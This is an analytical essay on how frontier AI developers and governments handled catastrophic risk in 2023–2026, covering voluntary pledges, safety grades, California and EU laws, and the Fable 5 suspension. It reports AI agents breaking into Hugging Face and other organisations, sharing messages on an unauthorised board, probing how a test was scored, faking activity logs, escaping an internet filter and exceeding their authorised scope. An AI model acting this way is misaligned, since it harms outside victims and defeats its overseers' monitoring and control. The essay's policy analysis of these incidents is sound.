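Thalidomide, Bhopal, Three Mile Island and the 737 MAX crashes all led to reforms. Regulators in these industries could start with poor rules and improve them later because even the worst accidents were small compared with the whole of society. An AI catastrophe on the largest scale would leave nobody to carry out reforms. Precautions before release are therefore more valuable for AI than they were in these industries, but officials will have to choose them without being able to learn from past accidents which ones work.

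## What developers have done where safety was left to them

Since 2023 frontier developers have mostly decided for themselves how much to do about catastrophic risk. California began to require some disclosure in January 2026, but for most of this period promises, lawsuits and reputation took the place of the inspectors and licences used in aviation and nuclear power. If the theory of externalities is right, we should expect developers to neglect the kinds of safety that mainly benefit outsiders, and to slow down only when they lose little by waiting or their rivals wait too.

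### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies made voluntary commitments to the White House, and nine more joined over the following year. Their promises included testing models before release, protecting model weights (the numbers a thief would need to copy a model) and labeling AI-generated content. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) used public evidence to score all sixteen companies against a rubric. The average score was 53 percent, ranging from 13 percent for Apple to 83 percent for OpenAI. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, averaged 74.4 percent, while the other ten companies averaged 40.7 percent.

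These scores measure the compliance that outsiders can see. Companies did best on labelling content and worst on guarding model weights, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025). Developers probably do care about theft, since a stolen model is a heavy loss to its owner. But a sensible company keeps the details of its security private, so secrecy may explain part of the low score. The White House had not set up a way to monitor the promises, and two years later outsiders still couldn't tell whether companies had kept many of them.

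Even a perfect score wouldn't show that the promises changed anything, because the companies might have done the same without signing. Developers already tested their models before 2023, partly because customers dislike products that misbehave.

The commitments companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 were stricter on paper. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) recounts that they agreed to define the level of risk they would treat as intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep the risk below it. They also promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025.

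A promise to publish a document is about the easiest kind to check. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, found that month that most of the original sixteen signatories had not met every part of the commitment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that had published a framework by November 2025, including the best-known developers: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. The other eight of the twenty signatories, including all three Chinese ones, had not published one and faced no formal penalty.

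A published framework may still commit a company to very little. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, graded the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it oversees that process. Scores were low, which Stelling and colleagues think may be natural in such a young field. The frameworks' vagueness is a more serious problem, because outsiders cannot predict what a company will do when a model becomes dangerous, or judge afterwards whether it did what it promised.

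### Grades from outside reviewers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives nine AI companies letter grades covering risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance, and information sharing. The index draws on public data and information from the companies, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. The institute is a campaign group that called for a pause in AI development in 2023. It used a panel of academics and governance experts for the previous edition, according to Fortune (2025).

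No major AI lab scored above a C+ in the 2026 AI Safety Index. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) gives Anthropic's score as 2.66, OpenAI's as 2.28 and Google DeepMind's as 2.01. xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral all failed. Meta rose from sixth place in the previous edition to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh.

eWeek cautions that the scores don't certify how safely any particular model behaves. They also reward openness. Only five of the eight companies in the previous edition answered the reviewers' questions, and a company that answers gives the reviewers more to credit. In that edition every company got a D or an F for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI more capable than humans. A low grade there may say as much about the state of the science as about the company's effort, since nobody has a proven plan to copy.

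Anthropic and xAI compete for the same customers under much the same American law, yet one came first and the other failed, so competition evidently leaves managers some freedom to be careful. This helps customers, who can choose the more careful company, but it does less for everyone else, because the developer with the worst precautions can cause a catastrophe no matter which company people buy from.

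Mistral came last even though it is based in the European Union, which has some of the world's strictest AI rules. This is weak evidence against regulation, because Mistral is a single company and European law also covers American models sold in Europe. The reviewers noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models, then reversed those policies between 2024 and 2026. The customers in those cases were governments, which fits Tabarrok's warning that the state may want more dangerous AI than the public does.

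### Pledges that depend on rivals

Anthropic's first safety framework, published in September 2023, included a pledge to stop training more powerful models if its safeguards couldn't keep up. The company dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy relies on published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the world could end up less safe.

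Other developers had already made their promises conditional. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind states in its framework that its adoption of the measures may depend on whether other companies adopt similar ones. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the Future of Life Institute's reviewers concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause.

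This is some of the most direct evidence for the race models, because developers themselves name their rivals' conduct as the reason. It isn't conclusive, since a company that simply wanted to keep training would give the same reason. Anthropic's argument is also better evidence that a pause would hurt Anthropic than that a pause would be useless. In Gan's model, one developer that slows down drastically on its own cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 57 percent, a huge benefit to the public, though that developer would probably lose the race.

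A conditional promise can also help. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, developers restrain each other because each will race if the other does. So companies that can see what the others are doing can reasonably offer to wait if the others wait. In the revised frameworks, developers mostly set out the other half of that bargain, the right to continue if rivals don't wait. The frameworks are also hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment, which made no exception for a developer whose competitors were less careful.

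### When test agents attacked outsiders

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, published an independent investigation in August. OpenAI had meant to isolate about 1,200 agents from one another, but they had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised shared board. About 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to find out how the test was scored.

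Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The harm therefore fell first on a company that had no say in how OpenAI ran the test. OpenAI was later affected too, because it had to investigate, contain the agents and interrupt its own training.

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured security tests, the earliest in April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reported that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems. Reuters reported a fourth incident in September. Meta and Google have disclosed breaches too.

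An accident doesn't prove that a developer spent too little on safety. In the earlier example, even the ideal amount of spending left a 0.2 percent chance of a $50 billion accident. The delays are better evidence of underspending. Hugging Face knew that somebody had attacked it before OpenAI knew who had done it, and Anthropic's first break-in came more than three months before the company told the public. Good monitoring would have shortened these delays, but the theory predicts that developers will neglect it because much of its benefit goes to potential victims.

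These attacks also resulted from safety tests, in which developers measure a model's hacking ability to learn how dangerous it is. A law requiring more testing might have caused more break-ins unless it also required developers to contain the models properly. A rule that applied only when a company releases a model to the public might not have covered this harm, because it happened during testing.

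The known damage was small enough for either developer to pay for. Liability should work fairly well in such cases if the victim can prove whose model attacked it. Hugging Face might have struggled to prove this if OpenAI hadn't traced the attack to its own agents and disclosed it. A duty to report incidents would therefore make ordinary lawsuits more effective, even without other safety rules.

### Why developers paused

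After the attacks, both companies gave up some development time. The table also includes OpenAI's later decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's later decision to delay its next model, both described at the start. The August entries come from OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

| 2026 | What the developer did | What came before |
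|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August | The attack on Hugging Face became public |
| August | Anthropic stopped outside hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks | Anthropic disclosed its models' break-ins |
| September | OpenAI paused other training, testing and use of tools for its most capable models | An agent in training got past an internet filter |
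| September | OpenAI shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests |
| November | Anthropic delayed training by six weeks and paused general releases | No security incident forced the delay |

A developer might pause because it expects to bear the harm itself, because it fears new laws, or because it wants better publicity. If it expects to bear the harm, it should respond to private warnings as well as public ones. If it fears new laws, pauses should become more common when legislation looks likely. If it wants better publicity, pauses should follow news coverage. All three pressures rose together in the second half of 2026, so the timing of pauses in that period is weak evidence of which motive was behind them.

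The August pauses fit every explanation, because both companies had just learned something alarming about their own systems, and so had the public. The September pause is equally ambiguous. In its report, OpenAI attributed the pause to an agent that had got past a filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. But OpenAI had also just disclosed that its agents had probed US government websites during the summer.

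OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence that developers have their own reasons to be careful. Internal tests showed the model exceeding its authority, and OpenAI gave up a planned release before the public had seen it fail. But a model that does this is also a bad product, since a business that asks an agent to tidy its files doesn't want it to change the payroll. The decision shows that OpenAI will delay a model with a fault that customers would notice, but it is weaker evidence of what OpenAI would do about a fault that harmed only other people.

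Anthropic's delay in November is harder to explain by a product fault, since the AI model didn't yet exist. Gan's race model, a rough guide here, predicts that a selfish developer would wait a month alone only if a month's wait by all three developers would raise the chance of avoiding catastrophe by about 9 percent, for example from 50 to 54 percent. Either Anthropic thinks waiting is about that valuable, or it loses less by waiting than the race model assumes, or it cares about more than its own profit. The delay also came just after its stock market listing, when a reputation for caution was valuable, and a few weeks after elections that gave Democrats control of the next Congress.

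Developers know that Congress may well try to legislate. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) describes proposals for federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation and compulsory incident reports, though members haven't agreed on which to pass. It cites a September poll in which 64 percent of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Developers also know that officials can act against a particular model, as the government did when it suspended Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. If fear of such action explains some of the pauses, government is partly responsible for them, and companies might show less restraint if the threat disappeared.

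The length of the pauses matters as well as the motive. OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers six days later. Several weeks may be enough to repair a test environment or install better monitoring, but that is far shorter than the delays of a year or more in Gan's model.

### The call for pacing and the White House Accord

In his September essay on pacing the frontier, Amodei proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside the companies, coordination among developers on speed, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first step unilaterally, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Musk and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, also said they support pacing. Fudenberg and Koh note that more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support an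 international effort to develop the tools that pacing would need.

The race models predict something close to this. A developer can admit outside evaluators without falling far behind, so companies were willing to do that alone. A developer that limited its speed alone would fall much further behind, so the leading companies asked for coordination on those limits. Their support for coordination could be sincere and still serve their interests. Critics whom Fudenberg and Koh cite warn that government intervention might mainly protect established companies and their profits. But a company that only wanted to keep out competitors would have less reason to invite outsiders to inspect its own work.

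Later in September the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord with President Trump. According to the Associated Press, the accord relies largely on voluntary measures, such as internal and external safety auditors, and leaves room for future regulation. Trump has encouraged the industry to police itself. NDTV Profit reported that he called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it.

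The accord improves on the 2023 commitments in one important way, because outside auditors could check whether companies keep their promises. How much the auditors find will depend on who chooses and pays them, as the Gujarat trial showed, and on what happens after a bad report. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which wants compulsory audits for all frontier developers, told the Associated Press that oversight is getting harder as models become more powerful.

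Of the three companies that failed the Future of Life Institute's ratings, only xAI signed the accord. The accord also sets no limit on speed, so Gan expects it not to slow the race.

### What a panel of experts expected

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts from 37 countries to judge 24 AI risks. They used the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, so the answers weren't a reaction to the attacks of 2026. The results are opinions about the future, so they can't show what regulation has achieved.

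For each risk, the experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause by 2030. The worst level, catastrophe, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths or a loss of more than $100 billion. They did this first assuming that companies and governments add no new precautions, and then assuming that both make "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks.

| Average chance of catastrophe by 2030 | No new precautions | Pragmatic precautions |
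|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 17% | 7% |
| Governance failure | about 14% | between 5% and 10% |
| Dangerous capabilities | 22% | 12% |

One anonymous expert put the chance of a catastrophe from governance failure at 40 percent, but that was not the panel's view. The experts were asked how much harm would follow from rules and oversight that don't keep up with AI, not how likely governments are to fail. Falling behind in this way is a failure to regulate well enough, whereas critics who speak of government failure usually mean an intervention that does harm. The experts therefore can't be cited as saying that governments would probably make matters worse.

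The better future includes voluntary work by companies as well as government action, so the fall of about ten percentage points for competitive dynamics isn't clear support for correcting the market. Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the precautions vague, so each expert may have imagined different ones, and they didn't ask which precautions would work or what they would cost. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, concludes that voluntary action alone is insufficient. That is a reasonable interpretation of the experts' worries, but the survey didn't test it.

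The value of cutting the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points is hard to estimate because it depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. If it would be a loss of $100 billion, the reduction saves $10 billion on average over five years. A rule that costs $4 billion a year, like the one in the earlier example, would then cost twice what it saved. If the catastrophe would be a million deaths, which US agencies would value at about $10 trillion, the same reduction is worth $1 trillion.

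The panel may have been too pessimistic. Some members nominated themselves, and members rated only the risks they claimed to know well. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that specialists tend to give extreme outcomes higher odds than forecasters with good track records. The estimates can't be added up, because a single disaster could count under several risks.

The experts agreed more closely on who would suffer. They rated users and the public as highly or extremely vulnerable to nearly every risk, and the developers of general-purpose models as only moderately to highly vulnerable. They held governments and these developers most responsible for prevention. This matches the economists' account of an externality, though some of the experts probably already knew that account.

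The experts disagreed about whether developers could solve the problem themselves. One expected companies to release models even when their own staff thought serious harm was probable, as car and chemical companies had done. Another thought a little coordination would help a lot, because every developer wants to avoid an AI version of Three Mile Island. That expert suggested a mutual insurer like the one Trout proposes, with small nudges from government to get it started.

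## What the first binding AI laws have changed

Under voluntary commitments, developers could promise little and drop a promise if a rival didn't match it. The European Union made some of the same precautions compulsory in August 2025, and California followed in January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed laws that take effect later. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to adopt and publish safety frameworks. Many developers were already doing that, so it is hard to tell how much the laws changed their conduct.

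### What the four laws require

| Law | When it applies | Whom it covers | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since January 2026 | Mainly companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have over $500m in yearly revenue | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report on each new model, report critical incidents |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 | Companies that supply such models in the EU, with extra duties above 10^25 operations | Document every model; for the largest, assess and reduce risks and report serious incidents |
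| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | Much the same companies as in California | Similar to California's, with 72 hours to report an incident |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Large frontier developers | Yearly independent audits of compliance |

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists ten subjects that a framework must cover, including how the company sets its danger thresholds and protects unreleased models from theft. With each new model, a large developer must publish a summary of its tests for catastrophic risk. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally and may not make materially false statements about its compliance. The law does not set a minimum level of safety for models, so a company that writes a weak framework and follows it still complies. An analysis for the California Assembly described this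 as "a very light-touch approach".

European law goes further by requiring developers of the largest models to reduce serious risks, regardless of what their own policies promise. Of the four laws, it comes closest to setting a minimum safety standard. But under the code of practice that most leading developers signed (Meta refused), each company decides how much risk is acceptable, subject to the European Commission's supervision.

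All four laws deal mainly with missing information. Outsiders can learn from frameworks and model reports what a developer does about risks they can't see, and officials can learn from incident reports when something has gone wrong. The Illinois audits should show whether the developers' statements are true, though the Gujarat trial suggests the audits' reliability will depend on who chooses and pays the auditors.

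None of the laws makes developers pay for the harm they cause. California can fine a developer for a missing report or a broken promise, but only up to $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic spent on computing every half hour in the first half of 2026. In the earlier example of a $50 billion accident, adding $1 million to the developer's loss would raise its safety spending by about $20,000. European fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide revenue, or $600 million for a company with sales of $20 billion. Fines that large are a good reason to obey the rules, but a developer that obeyed them and still caused a disaster would owe no fine.

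Ordinary liability law therefore governs compensation for harm. In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a stronger bill that would have clarified developers' liability and required outside audits, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). SB 53 may still help people who sue, since a published promise is useful evidence against a company that broke it.

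### Frameworks and model reports, before and after

According to the text of SB 53, the major developers had already made publishing a framework an industry practice. METR had counted twelve published frameworks by November 2025, two months before the law took effect. Some of those companies may have published because they expected regulation, so comparing the months before and after January 2026 could miss part of the law's effect. But this can't explain the first frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which all appeared before SB 53 was introduced.

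Under the law, a developer that ignores its framework now risks a fine as well as the embarrassment it risked in 2025. It must also publish and explain any important change to the framework within 30 days, so it can't quietly weaken its commitments.

Making promises enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate framework for complying with the Californian law and kept its older, more ambitious policy as a voluntary document. Two months later it dropped its pledge to pause, probably more because of competition than the law. But a company can use a separate compliance document to limit what a court could hold it to.

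The timing of model reports may offer a cleaner test. In 2025 Google published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro about three weeks after it first released the model, and xAI took about six weeks with Grok 4. California now requires the report at or before release. If such delays stop, the law will be a large part of the reason, since these companies didn't always publish on time without it. The reports themselves may not become more informative, because the law requires only summaries and lets companies remove trade secrets and use the documents they already produce.

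Critics doubt that anyone can check what developers disclose under California's SB 53. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that the law produces only "disclosure of intent", while catastrophic risk calls for verified compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that enforcement will depend on journalists, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general.

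California's AI law gives special whistleblower protection only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical incidents. An engineer outside that group who discovers a danger would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the narrow wording to late amendments. Winshell's earlier article, *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025), reports that the legislature weakened the law after lobbying by the technology industry. That fits Stigler's theory of how industries shape their own regulation, although the industry failed to block the law.

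### An attack that nobody had to report

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first serious test of California's reporting rules. On 10 August, an official of the state's Office of Emergency Services told a legislative hearing that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but most kinds of incident count only if someone is injured or a catastrophe occurs, meaning more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage. The theft of a model's weights, for example, doesn't count by itself if nobody is hurt.

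The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents had faked parts of their activity logs during a test of hacking rather than deception, so the attack arguably qualified. METR's account of the agents' behaviour came out more than two weeks after the hearing. However, the emergency office said in a statement to Mission Local that the law isn't meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company.

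OpenAI disclosed the attack anyway, but it restricted the investigation. METR and another research group, Redwood Research, could examine only events between 26 June and 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. A public investigator with legal powers would not have had to accept these limits.

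Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, believes that SB 1047 would have covered the attack. This is plausible, because that bill's definition of an incident included some cases of a model acting without a user's request. No one knows whether the audits it required would have prevented the attack.

The state will publish anonymised summaries of incident reports from January 2027. Until then, outsiders can't tell how many reports companies have filed, if any. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

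The gap did lead to pressure for a better law. In August OpenAI, which had opposed SB 1047, asked California to require monitoring of models during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. In September Newsom told state agencies to recommend wider incident reporting, outside evaluators and independent checks on frameworks. The state published its recommendations on 18 November (Varona, 2026, *Newsom Pitches Calif. As AI Safety Leader With Framework*).

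This is roughly how supporters hoped the law would develop. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with twelve co-authors, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules, since acting early may entrench bad policies and waiting may leave people exposed to harm. One co-author has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the state office that receives the incident reports. In the Hugging Face case, however, the evidence came from the victim, the developer and private investigators, and none of it depended on the law.

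### Enforcement

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI had classed GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it released in February 2026, as "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project claimed that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that it needed those safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*). OpenAI called the framework's wording ambiguous and admitted that it had no definitive test for such independence.

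The attorney general's office would not say whether it was investigating, so the public does not know whether OpenAI broke the law. But the dispute shows a weakness in enforcing promises that companies write themselves. If courts accept ambiguity as a defence, the vaguest framework will be the legally safest one to publish. A ruling against OpenAI would encourage developers to write clearly.

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He called the attack "entirely foreseeable" given how the company tested its models, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims, which rest on the state's unfair competition law and on public nuisance. Both bodies of law are much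 older than SB 53, so California could have brought a similar case without its AI law.

The state wants a judge to order changes in OpenAI's practices and take any profits it made through misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant. According to the complaint, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted each time as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the penalty would be about $400,000, which would matter far less than an order to change how OpenAI tests its models.

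OpenAI says California's suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the allegations. If disclosing incidents leads to lawsuits, companies may become less willing to do it voluntarily, which is an argument for making disclosure compulsory.

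### Compliance costs and European delays

Nobody seems to have measured what these laws cost a frontier developer. SB 53 probably adds little cost for companies that already published frameworks and model reports, though keeping every statement legally defensible takes lawyers' time. Investors don't appear to have left California. The Los Angeles Times cites a finding that the state attracted $366 billion of AI-related venture capital in 2026, about 90 percent of all venture capital in the country. But about half of it was linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and leaving the state wouldn't necessarily free a company from the law, which isn't limited to developers based in California.

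Europe has a longer record of AI products arriving late or not at all. Google's chatbot Bard reached the EU in July 2023, almost four months after its release in the United States and Britain. In 2024 Meta withheld a model that could process images, blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment, and Apple postponed its AI features. All three decisions came before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began. The main obstacles were privacy law for Google and Meta, and competition law for Apple. These delays show that European regulation can keep products from customers, but they can't be attributed to the AI Act.

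Researchers could measure the Act's own effect by comparing how long new models take to reach the EU and Britain, before and after August 2025. Any extra delay in the EU would be a drawback of the law if the model was safe, and possibly a benefit if the developer used the time to fix a fault. Delaying a release only in the EU would do little for safety, since a model that escapes its developer's control elsewhere can still attack computers in the EU.

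### Congress after the elections

The United States still has no comprehensive federal law on frontier AI. In November 2026 Democrats won majorities of at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate, as Lau and colleagues report. To pass such a law over a filibuster, they would still need the votes of four Republican senators. To override a veto by President Trump, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Trump signed an order in 2025 aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*.

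Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes a wide range of bills. The FRONTIER Act would require incident reports and independent audits, and would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend work on a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk". The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would pause advanced development until a new federal agency is in place. It is the closest of these bills to the limits on pace in the race models. The AI Agent Accountability Act and the CLAIM Act would let people sue the developers of AI agents over hacking. Those two come closest to making developers pay for harm, which the four existing laws largely do not address.

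Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, which Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes as an early, private version of a framework that Anthropic published in June. Among developers of very large models, the framework would cover only those with yearly AI revenue above $500 million or yearly AI research spending above $1 billion. These companies would have to test their models, publish safety plans and report major incidents. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would regularly review each company and would have 72 hours to report an imminent danger.

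The power to stop a model would be narrow. The department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington, and could do so only if there were a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. No other federal agency could suspend a model. The bill would also override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

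Critics can easily see regulatory capture in a bill that a regulated company wrote. The draft exempts small companies, so the usual suspicion that leading companies want to burden small rivals doesn't fit well. The protection it gives companies from other authorities is more suspicious. States could lose the power to impose stricter rules in some areas just as California is preparing them, and the government would find it harder to stop a model than under the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic has an obvious interest in that second change, since the government has already suspended one of its models.

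Supporters can answer that the draft would also bind Anthropic's less careful competitors, so paying for evaluators would no longer put a company at a disadvantage. It would require outside review nationwide, which goes further than SB 53. A judge would also protect developers from an official who acts on weak evidence or for political reasons, and can issue a temporary order quickly in an emergency.

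The argument for uniform rules is weaker where states require similar information. If California allows 15 days for an incident report and New York allows 72 hours, a developer can satisfy both by reporting within 72 hours. A single national rule would matter more if states started to require conflicting tests.

A true federal floor would let states pass stricter laws. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act so that it overrides only weaker state laws, though her Republican co-author hasn't agreed to the changes. Anthropic's draft gives up a good deal of state protection compared with that version, but it might still be better than no federal law because it would put outside evaluators in every large developer. However, the draft sets no general limit on speed.

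### What so short a record can establish

Anyone can see changes in disclosure by checking whether a framework exists, whether a model report appeared on time and whether a company explained a change to its policy. From 2027 the state's summaries should also show how many incidents developers report, though a rising number could mean that accidents are increasing or that developers are reporting them more honestly.

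Showing that a law caused a change will be harder. The leading developers all sell in California, New York and Europe, so they face nearly all the rules at once, and there is no similar group of developers that faces none. Very few frontier developers are close to California's $500 million threshold, so researchers can't easily compare companies just above it with those just below.

No AI disaster on the scale that SB 53 defines as catastrophic is known to have happened, before or after the law took effect. But eleven months is far too short to tell whether the law has made one less likely. If compliance cost developers a total of $100 million a year (an invented figure), the law would pay for itself by lowering the yearly chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in 100,000, a change far too small to observe.

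## How well governments have judged frontier models

The laws described above mostly require developers to publish what they do. In June 2026 the US government went much further and took two models away from everyone using them. That month is the best evidence so far of how officials judge frontier models in practice. Officials can make four kinds of error: they can stop a safe model, let a dangerous one through, measure something that has little to do with danger, or use a power meant for safety to get something else they want. The American record in 2026 contains possible examples of all four.

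### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. On the same day it gave Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a source close to the company who said that Anthropic had notified the government of the Fable launch several times and that officials had not objected.

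Two days later Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, warned officials that its researchers had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards against hacking. At least five other companies also called. According to NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act*, senior officials spent about 24 hours trying and failing to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily. Late in the afternoon of 12 June the Commerce Department sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's employees, could use either model. Anthropic couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone that night.

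Officials seem to have wanted the models taken offline. When Amodei realised this would have to happen, he called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who replied that it was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

It is less clear how much the government knew that Friday. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no details of the danger and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Bloomberg made the letter public four days later. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government had evaluated the risk itself. But S&P Global (2026) reports that when members asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that job belonged to the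 Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the department's small testing centre. He also confirmed that other departments had not formally reviewed the order. The government doesn't appear to have published CAISI's analysis, so outsiders can't check whether it came before or after the letter.

Anthropic then sent engineers to Washington. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the National Security Agency rejected the company's first changes as inadequate. On 26 June the Commerce Department let a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. Fable returned the next day with a new filter. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), in over 99 percent of cases the filter stops the technique that Amazon reported, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government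 earlier access to its most capable models, quick warnings about serious weaknesses, and staff and computing power for joint research.

### A fast response or a blunt one

In the government's favour, a credible company had reported a gap in the safeguards of a very capable model, and Anthropic, the developer, had declined to pause while officials investigated. The government acted within about a day, its testers insisted on better repairs, and it lifted the order once Anthropic had made them. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that none of this would have happened if Anthropic had fixed the problem or paused access when it first heard about the gap.

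The case against the order is that it may have prevented almost no harm. If attackers can get the same help from other models, removing one leaves them about as dangerous as before. In its own tests, Anthropic found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same software flaws that Fable had found, as described in Amazon's report. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but outside experts largely agreed. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read the report at Anthropic's request, thought the government's reaction was far out of proportion to it. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the order.

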